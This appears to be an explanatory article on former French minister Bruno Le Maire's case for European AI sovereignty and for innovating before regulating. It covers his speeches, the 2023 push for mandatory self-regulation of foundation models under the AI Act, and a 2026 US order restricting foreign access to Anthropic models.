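# Bruno Le Maire's case for European sovereignty in artificial intelligence

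## Who Le Maire is and where he made the argument

Bruno Le Maire (born 1969) is a French politician and writer who was France's minister of the economy and finance from May 2017 to September 2024. In office and afterwards, he argued that Europe must build its own artificial intelligence or depend on the United States and China for it. By early 2024 he was also arguing that Europe should innovate first and regulate afterwards. His position gave both claims weight because France took part in negotiating the European Union's law on AI and is home to Mistral AI, the best-known European developer of AI models.

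### Career

Le Maire studied literature at the École normale supérieure and politics at Sciences Po, and then graduated from the ENA, the school that trained much of France's administrative elite. He came up through the Gaullist right. According to *When might replaces right* (2026), a German review of his latest book, he was chief of staff to Dominique de Villepin and then agriculture minister under Nicolas Sarkozy, and tried and failed to rise within the conservative party Les Républicains before Emmanuel Macron made him economy minister in 2017. He speaks fluent German, which is relevant because most of his plans for European technology began with a deal between France and Germany.

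From 2022 Le Maire had a longer title, which Les Rencontres Économiques, a French economics conference, lists as minister for the economy, finance and "Industrial and Digital Sovereignty". During the 2023–24 session he told the defence committee of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, that sovereignty had become the pivot of economic policy because of the pandemic, the war in Ukraine and the trade tensions between China and the United States.

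Le Maire left politics in the summer of 2024, after Macron called snap elections, and handed over the ministry that September. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 53* (2025) records that when he testified under oath to a parliamentary inquiry on reindustrialisation in June 2025, he was a visiting professor in Lausanne and an outside strategic adviser to ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines. Three months later, the Reuters reporters Rose and Loeve interviewed him just after ASML had invested 1.3 billion euros in Mistral and become its top shareholder. Because of his role at ASML, he is no longer a disinterested former minister when he speaks about AI.

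He returned to government once, in October 2025, as defence minister in Sébastien Lecornu's cabinet, but resigned after a single day, in the middle of a budget crisis. His 2026 book, *Le temps d'une décision*, moves from that episode to the question of who still makes decisions in the world. *When might replaces right* reports that his answer is autocrats, "tech oligarchs" and financial giants, while the old nations and multilateral institutions look on. Le Maire also describes a Starlink antenna, the receiver for Elon Musk's satellite internet service, on the roof of a family house in rural France where nothing else has changed for centuries. The image illustrates dependence on American technology but is not a proposal about AI. The Reuters interview of September 2025 appears to be his latest substantive statement on AI policy.

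### The terms of the argument

*Technological sovereignty* is the ability of a state, or of Europe, to develop, run and control the technologies it relies on, without another power being able to cut off access. The phrase now appears in the names of official programmes, such as the "technological sovereignty package" that the European Commission proposed on 3 June 2026. The package is the latest in a series of initiatives that La Grande Conversation's *Échelle, vitesse et dépendance* (2026) traces back through a 2025 plan to make Europe an "AI continent". People who use the phrase disagree about how much technological sovereignty Europe needs. Some, such as Puel (2026) in *Pour une souveraineté technologique sélective*, argue for a selective approach, between the illusion of total sovereignty and resignation to "vassalisation".

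A *foundation model* is a large AI model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks, such as the models behind chatbots. The dependence that worries Le Maire starts at this level. A hospital or a carmaker that builds its software on another company's model usually needs that company's continued permission to run it, at whatever price the company sets. (A model with downloadable weights is a partial exception, because the user can keep a copy.)

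The *AI Act* is the European Union's 2024 law on AI. It sets duties according to how risky a use of AI is, so software for screening job applicants carries heavier obligations than a spam filter. It also sets duties for general-purpose models, however they are used. Legislators were still arguing over the text, and had not settled its definition of AI, when Le Maire began speaking regularly about AI in the autumn of 2023. In November 2023, Bianchini and Ancona wrote in *Artificial intelligence* that no definition of AI was universally accepted. They expected the Union to use the one that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had just updated.

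The *capital markets union* is the long-running EU project to merge national markets for shares, bonds and investment funds so that savings can flow across borders. Le Maire connected it to AI because, he argued, young technology companies need large sums from investors who accept a high chance of losing their money, and Europe's savings are divided among national markets. In *The future of the Capital Markets Union* (2019), a speech to a financial-sector audience, he blamed this division on the financial crisis, governments protecting local interests, and differences in how they tax capital. He also named AI, along with space and energy storage, as a race in which Europe had to invest more.

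### Where the argument came from

Le Maire's ministry was treating AI as a strategic asset before he had made much of a public argument about it. Business Recorder (2018) reported that in January 2018 France added AI and data storage to the sectors in which it would strictly oversee foreign shareholders. His argument took shape that November at a Franco-German business forum in Paris. In *Europe must become a "peaceful empire", says Minister*, Le Maire (2018) told executives that Europe had to assert itself between the American and Chinese empires. He borrowed the phrase "peaceful empire" from Tocqueville to describe the kind of power he meant. He called technological sovereignty one "brick" in it, after the euro and trade, and perhaps the most essential.

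Le Maire used AI to raise the alarm in that speech. He said a Chinese communications company had just set up an AI research centre in Shenzhen with 15,000 researchers, and that China was combining civilian and military AI while Europeans slept. He proposed public money for disruptive innovation, tighter screening of foreign buyers, and mergers to create companies large enough to fund their own research. He had in mind the merger of two train makers, Siemens and Alstom, which the European Commission later blocked.

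Five months later, on 10 April 2019, Le Maire gave a fuller version of his argument at the Sorbonne, at the fortieth anniversary of Ifri, the French institute of international relations. *The Future of Europe in the Context of Sino-American Competition* (Le Maire, 2019) now called technological sovereignty Europe's "number one priority" because political sovereignty depended on it. Elections to the European Parliament were six weeks away, which explains much of the speech. His opponents were French nationalists who wanted sovereignty without Europe, and he set out to show that this was impossible.

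Le Maire said that a future car will consist of an autonomous navigation system and an electric battery. If Europe makes neither, he argued, its carmakers will be left producing elegant bodywork, and two-thirds of the industry's value will go to China and the United States. Because no European country can match those two powers alone, he counted politicians who demand national sovereignty but refuse to pool European forces among those who "relinquish artificial intelligence to Shenzhen, to China or to the United States".

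That sentence is the only one in the speech that mentions AI by name. AI was one technology on a list in the 2019 argument, and he spent more time on cars and batteries. The car example also supports a weaker conclusion than the one he drew. It shows Europe losing income to foreign suppliers, which is serious, but a country can buy its batteries abroad for decades without anyone dictating its policy. To show that lost value leads to lost sovereignty, he needed a case in which the supplier used its position to give orders. The American sanctions on Iran were such a case, and he discussed them in the same speech under trade.

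Le Maire said Europe had no Google, Facebook or Amazon mainly because it had "not been able to pay". He put venture capital in 2018 at 100 billion euros in the United States, 80 billion in China and 20 billion in Europe. His point about the gap does not depend on the exact numbers, but they deserve some caution. He gave the same three numbers in his speech on the capital markets union, with the American one in dollars. At Ifri he described the American total as mergers, acquisitions and industrial construction, which is much broader than what investors normally mean by venture capital.

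Le Maire's argument that Europe should innovate before it regulates dates from the period of the AI Act. He did not make it in the 2018 speech or the Ifri speech, where, if anything, he was asking for more rules. He wanted a European tax on the digital giants and "technological borders" against foreign buyers, and he cited a Chinese company's takeover of the German robot maker Kuka as a warning.

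Le Maire's short book *Le nouvel empire* (Le Maire, 2019) came out a few days before the Ifri speech. According to the publisher's summary, the technological and financial strength of America and China forces Europe to choose between sovereignty and subjugation. De Vries (2019), in *Book Review*, found the case sensible and eloquent, "if disappointingly familiar". That is a fair description of the broad theme, since French politicians had long called for a Europe with power of its own. Le Maire made a more specific proposal at the employers' summer gathering that year. According to Medef's *Demain l'Europe*, he proposed to do for AI what France and Germany were doing for car batteries, on which France planned to spend around 2 billion euros with the help of state aid.

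In March 2019 Le Maire asked a committee of the Assemblée nationale whether Europe was a free-trade zone open to the United States and China or a sovereign economic power. In June 2025, out of office and under oath, he asked the inquiry almost the same question, whether Europe was a large market or a power.

### The word "vassal"

In feudal law, a vassal held land from a lord and owed him service. In French debate about America, the word means a country that keeps its flag and parliament but takes orders from abroad. Le Maire's documented uses of the word are about subjects other than AI, though it sums up his fear about AI well.

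Le Maire spoke on the radio station Europe 1 on 11 May 2018, days after Donald Trump had pulled the United States out of the nuclear agreement with Iran. Washington was re-imposing sanctions that applied to any foreign company with American links. Firstpost's *France urges Europeans to stand up to Donald Trump over Iran nuclear* (2018) quotes him asking whether Europeans wanted to be "vassals who obey decisions taken by the United States". Mediapart's *France slams US moves to sanction firms trading with Iran* has another translation of the same sentence, with the vassals "deferring with a curtsy and a bow".

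The threat was credible because European firms relied on the American banking system. Republican lawmakers predicted that the firms would comply rather than risk losing access to it, whatever their governments promised. Washington Examiner's *France* reports that Le Maire responded by asking for European financial tools independent of the United States. Technological sovereignty concerns the same problem, a foreign government's ability to withhold a service that everyone needs, but the Iran case cannot settle whether AI works the same way.

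Le Maire used the word again in Brussels on 8 November 2019, the day after Macron gave an interview to *The Economist*. He warned that the European Union risked "vassalisation", now by China as well as the United States, unless it asserted its economic and financial power against them, according to Agence Europe's *Europe must refuse "vassalisation", urges Bruno Le Maire*. *AI sector needs European champions, says France's Le Maire* (Yaïche, Crofts and Newman, 2019) quotes him as saying the same day that Europeans were "condemned to use American digital champions" and asking, "Do we want to do the same thing with AI?"

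Le Maire does not warn in either report that Europe will become a vassal in AI, though he may have done so elsewhere. At Ifri he called the alternative to his peaceful empire "subservience", in the institute's English translation, but he was talking about the whole European project. He used a milder and more hopeful word when discussing AI in 2024. In *Discours de Bruno Le Maire à l'occasion de l'ouverture du Hub*, Le Maire (2024) spoke of Europe winning its "indépendance" in AI while thanking Google for opening a research centre in Paris.

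### The main occasions

Le Maire's next cluster of statements after 2019 began in the autumn of 2023, when chatbots had made foundation models a concern for finance ministers and the AI Act was close to its final form. His audiences shifted from business forums and think tanks to fellow ministers negotiating the law and the American companies he wanted Europe to catch up with.

- **30 October 2023, Rome:** a meeting on AI with the German and Italian economy ministers.
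- **2 November 2023, Bletchley Park, England:** the British government's AI Safety Summit, before ministers and AI companies.
- **15 February 2024, Paris:** the opening of Google's AI hub, before its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and French officials.
- **23 February 2024, Ghent, Belgium:** a meeting of EU finance ministers.
- **May 2024, Paris:** the technology fair VivaTech, which Davies (2024), in *VivaTech 2024*, covered as it opened; he gave an interview there to the American broadcaster CNBC, which Newsio's *France is aiming to become a global AI superpower* (2024) reproduces.
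- **12 June 2025, Paris:** the National Assembly's inquiry on reindustrialisation, as a sworn witness.
- **September 2025, Paris:** the interview with Reuters, as an adviser to ASML.

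## Why he said Europe needs its own AI

Le Maire presented parts of his argument to different audiences. Together, they make the case that Europe needs its own AI firms and models to avoid depending on others. In his account, a handful of firms in one or two countries hold the chips, the foundation models and the skills needed to build more of them. Whoever holds these can set the terms on which others use them, or refuse to supply them.

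The first two steps alone do not show that Europe needs its own AI, because a buyer who fears a supplier can also spread its purchases among several suppliers, keep a copy of a model with downloadable weights, or control something the supplier needs. Le Maire had to show that these protections were too weak, and he mostly did so by appealing to history. In October 2023 he told a conference held by Bpifrance, the French public investment bank, that France and Europe had to create their own generative AI, which produces text and images. "Let's not let ourselves be overtaken a second time by American or Chinese technologies," he said, according to Bloomberg Law's *France's Le Maire Calls for Increased Tech Innovation Investment* (2023). The first time was presumably the rise of Google, Facebook and Amazon, which he had been lamenting since 2019.

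The comparison implies that early leaders in AI will be as hard to dislodge as the early leaders of the internet. Jean-Noël Barrot, France's digital minister at the time, was more explicit. Tech Monitor (2023) quotes him as saying that Europe had to develop generative models "over the coming months" to avoid depending on foreign ones for years and decades. Mehdi Triki of Hub France IA, an industry association, agreed about the American lead but thought Europe would find it very hard to catch up, because the American models had cost so much to build and so many people already used them. If the lead is as durable as Le Maire feared, that is also a reason to doubt his remedy. Triki advised French firms to sell to businesses that worry about data protection and legal compliance.

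### Bletchley Park and the Nvidia figure

Le Maire made his most specific comments about concentration in the AI industry at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. His main example was Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips used to train large models. Bloomberg Law's *France's Le Maire Says Nvidia's AI Dominance Stifles Competition* (2023) reports that he blamed its dominance for "growing inequalities" between countries and for stifling fair competition. He told reporters that it "would be a failure for all of us" if a single country had all the technologies, companies, devices and skills.

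He also said that Nvidia owned 92 per cent of graphics processing units (GPUs). This cannot be literally true, because Nvidia sells its chips to cloud companies, laboratories and governments, which then own them. The figure is plausible as a share of sales, most likely of GPUs for data centres. It would be too high for all GPUs, because many ordinary computers use graphics circuits from Intel or AMD. It would also leave out the AI chips that Google designs for itself, which are not GPUs.

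Nvidia's share of sales measures its power over future chip purchases. Chips already running in European data centres would keep working if relations with the United States worsened, but the owner of a model that customers use over the internet could cut off access the same day. Le Maire did not distinguish between these two kinds of dependence. Nvidia also relies on suppliers outside the United States. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes its most advanced chips using machines from ASML in the Netherlands. Europe therefore controls a part of the supply chain that the Americans cannot easily replace. Le Maire later became an adviser to ASML.

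His complaint about competition is in tension with his earlier position. Yaïche and colleagues reported that when he called for European AI champions in 2019, he dismissed concerns that they might harm competition. The two positions are compatible if he was thinking of the world market, where a strong European firm would give buyers another choice, though a champion formed by merger could reduce choice within Europe.

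### A "European OpenAI"

Computer Weekly's *AI Summit not the place for human rights, says French finance minister* reports that at Bletchley he also called for regulation that would let a "European OpenAI" emerge, a counterpart to the American company behind ChatGPT. He said Europe needed "our own artificial intelligence built on the local model".

Four years earlier he had used a different comparison. In August 2019 he and Peter Altmaier, then Germany's economy minister, proposed an "Airbus" of AI, according to the headline of Agence Europe's *Peter Altmaier and Bruno Le Maire want to create an "Airbus of artificial intelligence"*. Airbus grew out of a consortium in which European governments pooled their national aircraft industries to compete with Boeing. OpenAI began as a small laboratory, grew with private money, especially from Microsoft, and trained its models on Nvidia's chips. A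 European copy of OpenAI would therefore own its models but still depend on others for hardware, and possibly for capital.

Le Maire returned to the subject at VivaTech in May 2024, the week the EU gave the AI Act its final approval. "France is the leader on artificial intelligence in Europe," he told CNBC in an interview reproduced by Newsio. Microsoft had just committed 4 billion euros to France. Le Maire called the company "much welcome" but said the challenge was "to have our own devices, our own scientists". He wanted AI "being created and being developed in France".

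Le Maire's claim that France led Europe in AI was doubtful. CNBC cited data from Dealroom, a company that tracks start-ups, showing that British firms had raised more than twice as much AI investment as French ones. Le Maire could have replied that Britain had left the EU, or that Mistral was building foundation models while much of the British money went elsewhere, but the article doesn't report him doing so. The French companies also had large American backers. Microsoft had invested in Mistral, and H, a start-up much discussed at the fair, had raised 220 million dollars from investors including Amazon and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt.

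He also shifted from Europe's interests to France's. Three months before VivaTech, at Google's hub in Paris, he had said "we want to be first" in AI in Europe. A German manufacturer that switches from an American model to a French one still depends on a foreign supplier. It may well be safer, since France and Germany are both bound by EU law and share a market and a court. That is a good argument for a European supplier, but Le Maire tended to assume it, and he was not the best person to make it because he also wanted France to lead.

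Some people who wanted France to succeed thought Le Maire had the wrong target. Maxime Lhoustau, an analyst at the French venture capital firm Elaia, told Tech Monitor in 2023 that France could produce leaders in fields such as diagnostics and drug discovery, though "maybe not on the foundational side". Cyril Vart of the consultancy EY Fabernovel feared that France was preparing champions "that the Americans can just buy out". Le Maire kept the larger goal but allowed more time for it, which would prolong the dependence he warned about. In September 2025 he told Rose and Loeve that Europe had the industries and know-how to become an AI power "in the next decades" if it overcame its fragmentation.

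### Why he welcomed Google

Although Le Maire feared American technology, he thanked Google for coming to Paris when it opened its AI hub there in February 2024. He told its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that working with Google was a "chance", which in French means an opportunity or a piece of good fortune. He promised further decisions to attract foreign investors. He also admitted that the United States was ahead, and said that he liked competition.

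He answered the apparent contradiction with two examples. He reminded Pichai that Arthur Mensch had started at Google, grown there, left, and founded Mistral. He then named Joëlle Barral, a French scientist at Google, and said he fully intended to get her back one day so that she could found a company too. As he saw it, a rich foreign laboratory gives French researchers a reason to stay in Paris and teaches them to build systems at a scale no French employer can afford, and some then leave and take what they know into companies of their own.

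The evidence for this goes beyond Mensch. Tech Monitor describes Mistral's founders as former researchers at Meta and Google. Imran Ghory of the investment firm Blossom Capital told CNBC that the two companies' laboratories had created "a training ground" and that, by 2024, many of their researchers and engineers were starting companies.

The same laboratories also take people away from French companies. In 2023 ION Analytics reported that Meta's and Nvidia's sites around Paris had attracted many local engineers, which advisers to the sector described as the sector's main problem. The work of engineers who stay at these laboratories belongs to their employer. James Manyika, a senior Google executive, said at VivaTech that the Paris hub had developed much of Gemma, a small Google model. Google released Gemma for anyone to download, so France lost less than it might have, but the decision was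 Google's. The answer to Le Maire's critics depends on how many engineers leave to found companies and how many never do, but nobody in this debate offered a count.

Even if the ratio is good, Le Maire's reply covers only skills, one of the things he said were concentrated abroad. Researchers who leave Google take their skills with them, but not its chips or its money, and Le Maire himself noted that Mistral kept cooperating with Google after its founder had left. His argument that France can use a rival's laboratory to train people who will later compete with it is a reasonable defence against the charge of inconsistency, but a weaker one against the charge that France was deepening its dependence in the meantime.

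He held a similar view of China. At Bletchley, reporters asked whether governments could work with Beijing given its record on human rights. "It depends if you want to be efficient or not," he answered, adding that it would be a mistake to leave China out of talks on such a large technological change. This is consistent with his argument from dependence, because agreeing on safety rules with a country gives it no power over anyone's supply of chips or models, and the risks under discussion cross borders. His reply on human rights was less convincing. He told Computer Weekly that the summit was not the right place to discuss them, although the EU and all 28 governments present had just signed a declaration that listed protecting human rights among the issues AI policy must address.

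By 2025 he wanted to apply the logic of the Google hub to Chinese industry as well. He told Rose and Loeve that Europe had fallen behind in car batteries and should make Chinese companies transfer technology in return for access to its market. He said Europeans had long been "imitated powers" and would now have to become "an imitating power".

### The American order of June 2026

When Le Maire made these arguments, the US had not yet cut Europeans off from an AI model, and the possibility was hypothetical. Then, on 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, on national security grounds, to stop foreign nationals from using its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied to foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to CADE Project's *Anthropic disables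 Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the company shut both models down for every customer to be sure of complying.

The government feared that users could get around the models' security guardrails, according to Fortune (2026). Officials were particularly worried about Chinese access, according to Semafor reporting cited by ActuIA, a French publication on AI. Two weeks after the order, the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". On 30 June it lifted the restrictions on Fable 5, which had been unavailable for 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that the government had been working to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests,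 according to Fortune.

The reaction in Paris resembled Le Maire's speeches. Xavier Albertini, a centre-right deputy, told the Assemblée nationale that AI was no longer a market but a weapon. Roland Lescure, who now holds Le Maire's old post, replied with some irony. Assemblée nationale's *Intelligence artificielle française et européenne* (2026) records him comparing Washington to the *arroseur arrosé*, the gardener soaked by his own hose, because the order had forced American companies to do without the model too. In a graver answer to another deputy, recorded in Assemblée nationale's *Accès à Fable 5*, he said that France's development and prosperity would suffer if someone used such a model against it or denied it access, and that France had to use every means to build a sovereign French and European AI.

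The prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, said that France could not accept "new strategic dependencies in digital technologies" and promised more public money for AI. He also announced that the domestic intelligence service, the DGSI, would replace software from the American company Palantir with software from a French firm, ChapsVision. France and Germany issued a joint statement on digital sovereignty and planned a common catalogue of "sovereign digital solutions", Maddyness reported from VivaTech. Le Maire, by then out of politics, does not appear to have commented publicly on the order.

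The episode confirms the second step of his argument, that an American decision can remove a leading model from European use overnight and without notice. Three days after the order, the French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, published *Dependence Day?* (2026), a note that described the order as a step towards making such cut-offs normal. The order also showed a weakness in Le Maire's defence of the Google hub. A French engineer who learns the trade inside an American company can lose access to that company's best models because of their nationality.

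In other respects the case is weaker than the speeches in Paris implied. Washington withheld a product for its own reasons, and Americans lost it too. It made no demand of Europe, whereas it had expected European firms to obey when it re-imposed sanctions on Iran. The order covered two models from one company, so European customers could turn to other suppliers for those 18 days, but many of those suppliers were also American. Around the same time, Axios noted, OpenAI released its new model GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers. Buying from several companies protects a customer if one of them fails, but gives little protection against a government that has authority over them all.

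### The case for selective sovereignty

It is a separate question how much of the technology Europe would have to own to be safe. The National (2026) reported in August that 70 to 80 per cent of Europeans use American AI models. That indicates the scale of the task, though many of those people could switch chatbots quickly and with little loss.

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, wrote the essay on selective sovereignty that Puel posted in *Le Grand Continent* in September 2026. It opens with the June order, which cut Europe off from a model that many of its companies were beginning to rely on. In Bradford's view, the order revealed how severely dependence harms Europe. She therefore accepts Le Maire's diagnosis, but she disagrees with anyone who concludes that Europe can do everything itself.

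In the Assemblée nationale that June, Albertini wanted France to master the whole chain, from talent and electricity to computers, chips and models. No country does that today. Even the United States relies on Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines. Paul Midy, a deputy from Macron's party, asked how the French would feel if their nuclear deterrent or their Rafale fighter jets depended on a decision by Donald Trump. A left-wing deputy called out that they should already be worried, since some of the Rafale's components now come from abroad. France still counts the Rafale as a sovereign aircraft, so even in defence, sovereignty has in practice meant controlling the parts that matter most and accepting some risk on the others.

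Midy also compared the task to building the French nuclear bomb, which he said had taken fifteen years from de Gaulle's decision in 1958, although France tested its first bomb in 1960. The comparison makes the case for full independence look stronger than it is. A deterrent works once it is good enough, even if a rival has a better one, whereas an AI model that matched the best in the world last year may be no use against an attacker who has this year's. Last year's model will often be good enough to summarise hospital notes or answer customers. A selective policy has to separate these uses and spend scarce money where being cut off or behind would do the most harm.

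Lescure was already distinguishing between applications, telling deputies that France must depend only on itself for "extremely sovereign" ones such as defence. But the decision to replace Palantir's software at the DGSI, which had used it for roughly ten years, shows how slow even a narrow choice can be to carry out. Palantir replied that its contract, renewed the previous December for three years, remained fully in force, and the government gave no date for the switch.

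Le Maire advocated full independence but often pursued it selectively. In June 2023 he told CNBC, in another interview that Newsio reposted, that he wanted Europe to have its own AI companies and also to cooperate with the United States on "some key devices". He did not say which devices Europe could safely leave to the Americans, though a selective policy depends on such a list. The list is hard to write for AI because companies use the same general-purpose model for trivial and vital work, and may not learn which uses are vital until someone turns the model off. European industry has not given up on the larger ambition. On 3 December 2026 eight European groups joined forces at a summit in Paris to "win the AI race", according to Euronews' *Sommet des Tech Creators à Paris* (2026).

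## Why he wanted innovation before regulation

At the opening of Google's AI hub in February 2024, Le Maire said that Europe usually regulated before innovating and promised the opposite: "nous allons innover avant de réguler" ("we are going to innovate before regulating"). He added that regulation was all very well, but that people who start by regulating an innovation generally do so because they have not mastered it. He preferred to innovate first and then put up "toutes les barrières qui sont nécessaires" ("all the barriers that are necessary"), but he gave no date for doing so and did not say how anyone would know that the time had come.

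The verb he used, *maîtriser*, can mean to understand something or to have command of it. If he meant understanding, lawmakers have a reason to wait and learn, because they will probably write bad rules for a technology they do not understand. If he meant command, his argument would be that Europeans regulate AI because Americans build it and rules are the only power Europe has left. That may be true, but the rules would then be a result of Europe's weakness, and postponing them would not give it more engineers or data centres.

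Le Maire's remarks in Rome the previous October suggest that he was concerned with control. "Before we think of regulation, we have to think of innovation and financing," he said, according to Meta.mk's *Europeans to join forces to compete against US and China on AI*. He added, "It is innovation that makes regulation." He seems to have meant that whoever builds the leading systems ends up setting the norms for everyone else.

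Cédric O, a former French digital minister who helped found Mistral, developed the same idea under oath before a parliamentary inquiry in May 2026. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Cédric O* (2026), he said that big American companies had shaped Europe's future more than its legislators had, and that regulation would always arrive too late. He argued that nobody could defend European values without European companies. This connects the slogan to Le Maire's fear of dependence. It is a good argument for building companies, but it gives no reason to delay a law in the meantime.

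Le Maire also argued from history that if the authorities had set the rules for aviation before inventors built planes and died in them, or for radiation before Marie Curie did her work, none of it would have happened. Curie is an awkward example because she died of a blood disease probably caused by her exposure to radiation. Aviation supports his argument better, but the early pilots mostly risked their own lives, whereas a company that releases a faulty AI model mostly puts other people at risk.

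### Three meanings of the slogan

A politician who wants innovation before regulation may want legislators to wait, to regulate the uses of AI rather than the underlying models, or to make compliance less expensive for companies. These demands are separate. A strict law on the use of AI in hiring that was passed tomorrow and was expensive to comply with would meet only the second.

Taken plainly, most of Le Maire's remarks support delaying regulation, including those at Google's hub and in Rome. Computer Weekly reports that at Bletchley Park he also said innovation must precede regulation. But negotiators had agreed on the AI Act in the December before he spoke at Google's hub, and the European Parliament was due to approve it on 13 March 2024, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. His position could still influence how the authorities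 applied the law, but it was too late to affect whether Europe would have one.

Other people argued for regulating uses instead of models. On 17 November 2023 Emmanuel Macron told a start-up event that the law should "regulate the uses, rather than the technologies themselves", as AFP's *France's Macron warns against 'punitive' AI regulation* (2023) reports. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, compared a foundation model to the programming language C, in a statement that Willison (2023) reproduces. He said that criminals can write malware in C, but governments ban the malware instead of regulating the language.

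Mensch has also complained that "regulation favours the big players" because the large American platforms can absorb legal expenses that weigh heavily on a start-up, Paperjam reported in *Luxembourg held up as an example by Arthur Mensch*. While the EU was discussing how to streamline the AI Act, seven European companies, including Siemens, Nokia and Mistral, asked policymakers to "reduce and simplify Europe's digital rules", according to The Stack.

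### The Rome communiqué

The joint statement from the Rome meeting of 30 October 2023, which appears in the Italian Embassy in Paris's *Italia, Germania e Francia rafforzano la cooperazione sull'intelligenza artificiale*, is mainly about administrative burden. In it, Le Maire, Robert Habeck of Germany and Adolfo Urso of Italy welcomed progress towards "the World's first regulation on AI systems". They did not ask the EU to delay the law, but they did ask for less unnecessary bureaucracy, faster permits for investment projects and simple, predictable rules for small companies.

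Le Maire's own contribution to the statement was milder than his remark to reporters that day, and put innovation and regulation side by side. He said he was happy to be planning common projects "while ensuring that the risks are mitigated through the upcoming European legislation on AI". Habeck, by contrast, wanted rules "where specific risks arise in application", which comes close to saying that the law should not regulate models themselves. He also wanted quicker decisions, warning that if Europe took three and a half years, it would "end up regulating a market that no longer exists".

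### Mandatory self-regulation

The dispute over foundation models came into the open ten days later, on 9 November. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), several governments told a technical committee of the EU Council, where member states negotiate, that they opposed any rules for these models. The Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early because they had nothing left to discuss. Euractiv (2023) reported that France had led the opposition, joined by Germany and Italy.

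The governments of Italy, France and Germany circulated their alternative, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), on 18 November. They wrote that the "inherent risks" came from how people apply AI systems, not from the technology. They opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models and proposed *mandatory self-regulation*, under which codes of conduct would bind the makers of models in place of detailed legal duties.

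The mandatory part was a "model card", which every developer would have to publish for each foundation model, explaining how it worked, what it could do and what its limits were. The paper gave examples of what the industry already disclosed, such as the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the intended uses, studies of bias and results of security tests in which people try to make the model misbehave. A public body "could" check the cards. Companies could report a developer that broke the code, and the authority would publish suspected violations.

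There would be no sanctions at first. The EU could create a system of sanctions after an observation period of unstated length if developers had repeatedly broken the transparency rules and failed to correct the breaches, but it would first have to analyse the failures and assess the impact. A developer that ignored the code would therefore have risked bad publicity, but would have faced a fine only if legislators later agreed to introduce one.

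The paper also rejected a "two-tier approach", which would have placed heavier duties on the most powerful models. Although those models were mostly American, the governments feared that a code binding only the big providers would reduce trust in smaller European ones, according to The Decoder.

Meyer (2023) pointed out in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* that, in practice, the law would have covered the application ChatGPT but not GPT-4, the model that powered it. An official of the European Parliament told Euractiv that the paper was "a declaration of war". Axel Voss, a German member of the Parliament, replied that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information, "which is exactly what we ask for in the AI Act". If he was right, the two sides agreed on much of what developers should disclose, and their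 main dispute was whether developers could be punished for failing to disclose it.

The final law went against the three governments on that point. It puts transparency duties on the makers of all general-purpose models, and further duties on the makers of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Corporate Europe Observatory said only GPT-4 had reached that threshold at the time. According to BABL AI's *France, Germany, and Italy Reach Agreement on AI Regulation*, the rules are enforceable and carry penalties, and the European AI Office helps to oversee them. The governments still won a good deal, because negotiators dropped most of the binding obligations the Parliament had wanted, including checks on fundamental rights. Mensch called the result "perfectly manageable for us".

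### Le Maire's part in the paper

The joint paper names governments but no ministers, so Le Maire's responsibility for it has to be inferred, and the best evidence is the wording. The Rome communiqué, issued in his name, calls for rules that favour innovation and match the level of risk, and for relief from "unnecessary administrative burdens on Companies" that would hold back European innovation. The November paper repeats the passage almost word for word, including the capital C in "Companies", so whoever drafted one text evidently had the other at hand.

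Le Maire does not appear to have defended mandatory self-regulation in his own words. It is fair to call it his government's policy, and one he helped to prepare in Rome, but Macron was saying the same thing, and Jean-Noël Barrot, the digital minister, did more of the public arguing. Barrot, who worked under Le Maire at the economy ministry, named him as an ally when he defended French policy on 20 December 2023. According to the record of the Sénat (2023), he began "With Bruno Le Maire," and senators on the right interrupted to ask where Le Maire was. In Germany, Volker Wissing, the digital minister, publicly welcomed the agreement, telling Reuters that Europe had to regulate applications "if we want to play in the top AI league worldwide", as Inquirer's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023) reports.

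Five days after the Google speech, Ledoux (2024), a deputy in Macron's party, asked Le Maire's ministry in a written question, *Intelligence artificielle*, what the state's strategy for regulating AI was. The question was transferred to the digital ministry, which suggests how the work was divided. It lapsed unanswered that June, when the parliament's term ended.

### What he said about danger

Le Maire acknowledged that AI posed risks. "Nobody really knows what the risks on the longer term might be," he said at Bletchley, and he wanted governments and companies to work together to put in place "the first pillars" of regulation. According to Fox News, he said in a press release about the next summit, which France was to host, that "certain developments and uses of AI pose security risks" and that international cooperation was the best way to deal with them. Even at Google's hub, he said that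 AI could manipulate data as well as spread knowledge.

These statements fit the slogan if he had two sets of rules in mind: a few international ones, agreed early, against the gravest dangers, and detailed European ones later for everything else. But he never set out such a division, and at Bletchley he made both points in the same session with reporters. His uncertainty about the long term can justify waiting until people know more, but it can equally justify *precautionary regulation*, meaning rules that a government sets before anyone has shown harm, because the possible harm is serious. A promise to regulate later is reassuring only if any harm done in the meantime is small or reversible.

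The press release is harder to reconcile with the November paper than with the slogan. Le Maire said that *developments* of AI, and not only its uses, posed security risks. Little more than two weeks after the Bletchley summit, his government signed the paper, which attributed the inherent risks to applications of AI. Computer Weekly had also reported a consensus at the summit that AI firms could no longer be left to assess themselves, which a code of conduct without sanctions would largely have let them do.

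Dragos Tudorache, who helped steer the AI Act through the Parliament, was an ally of Macron in Brussels and belonged to the liberal group that included Macron's party. Shortly before the Rome meeting, he told Le Monde that voluntary commitments were not enough, as experience with social networks had shown (Piquard, 2023).

### The objections

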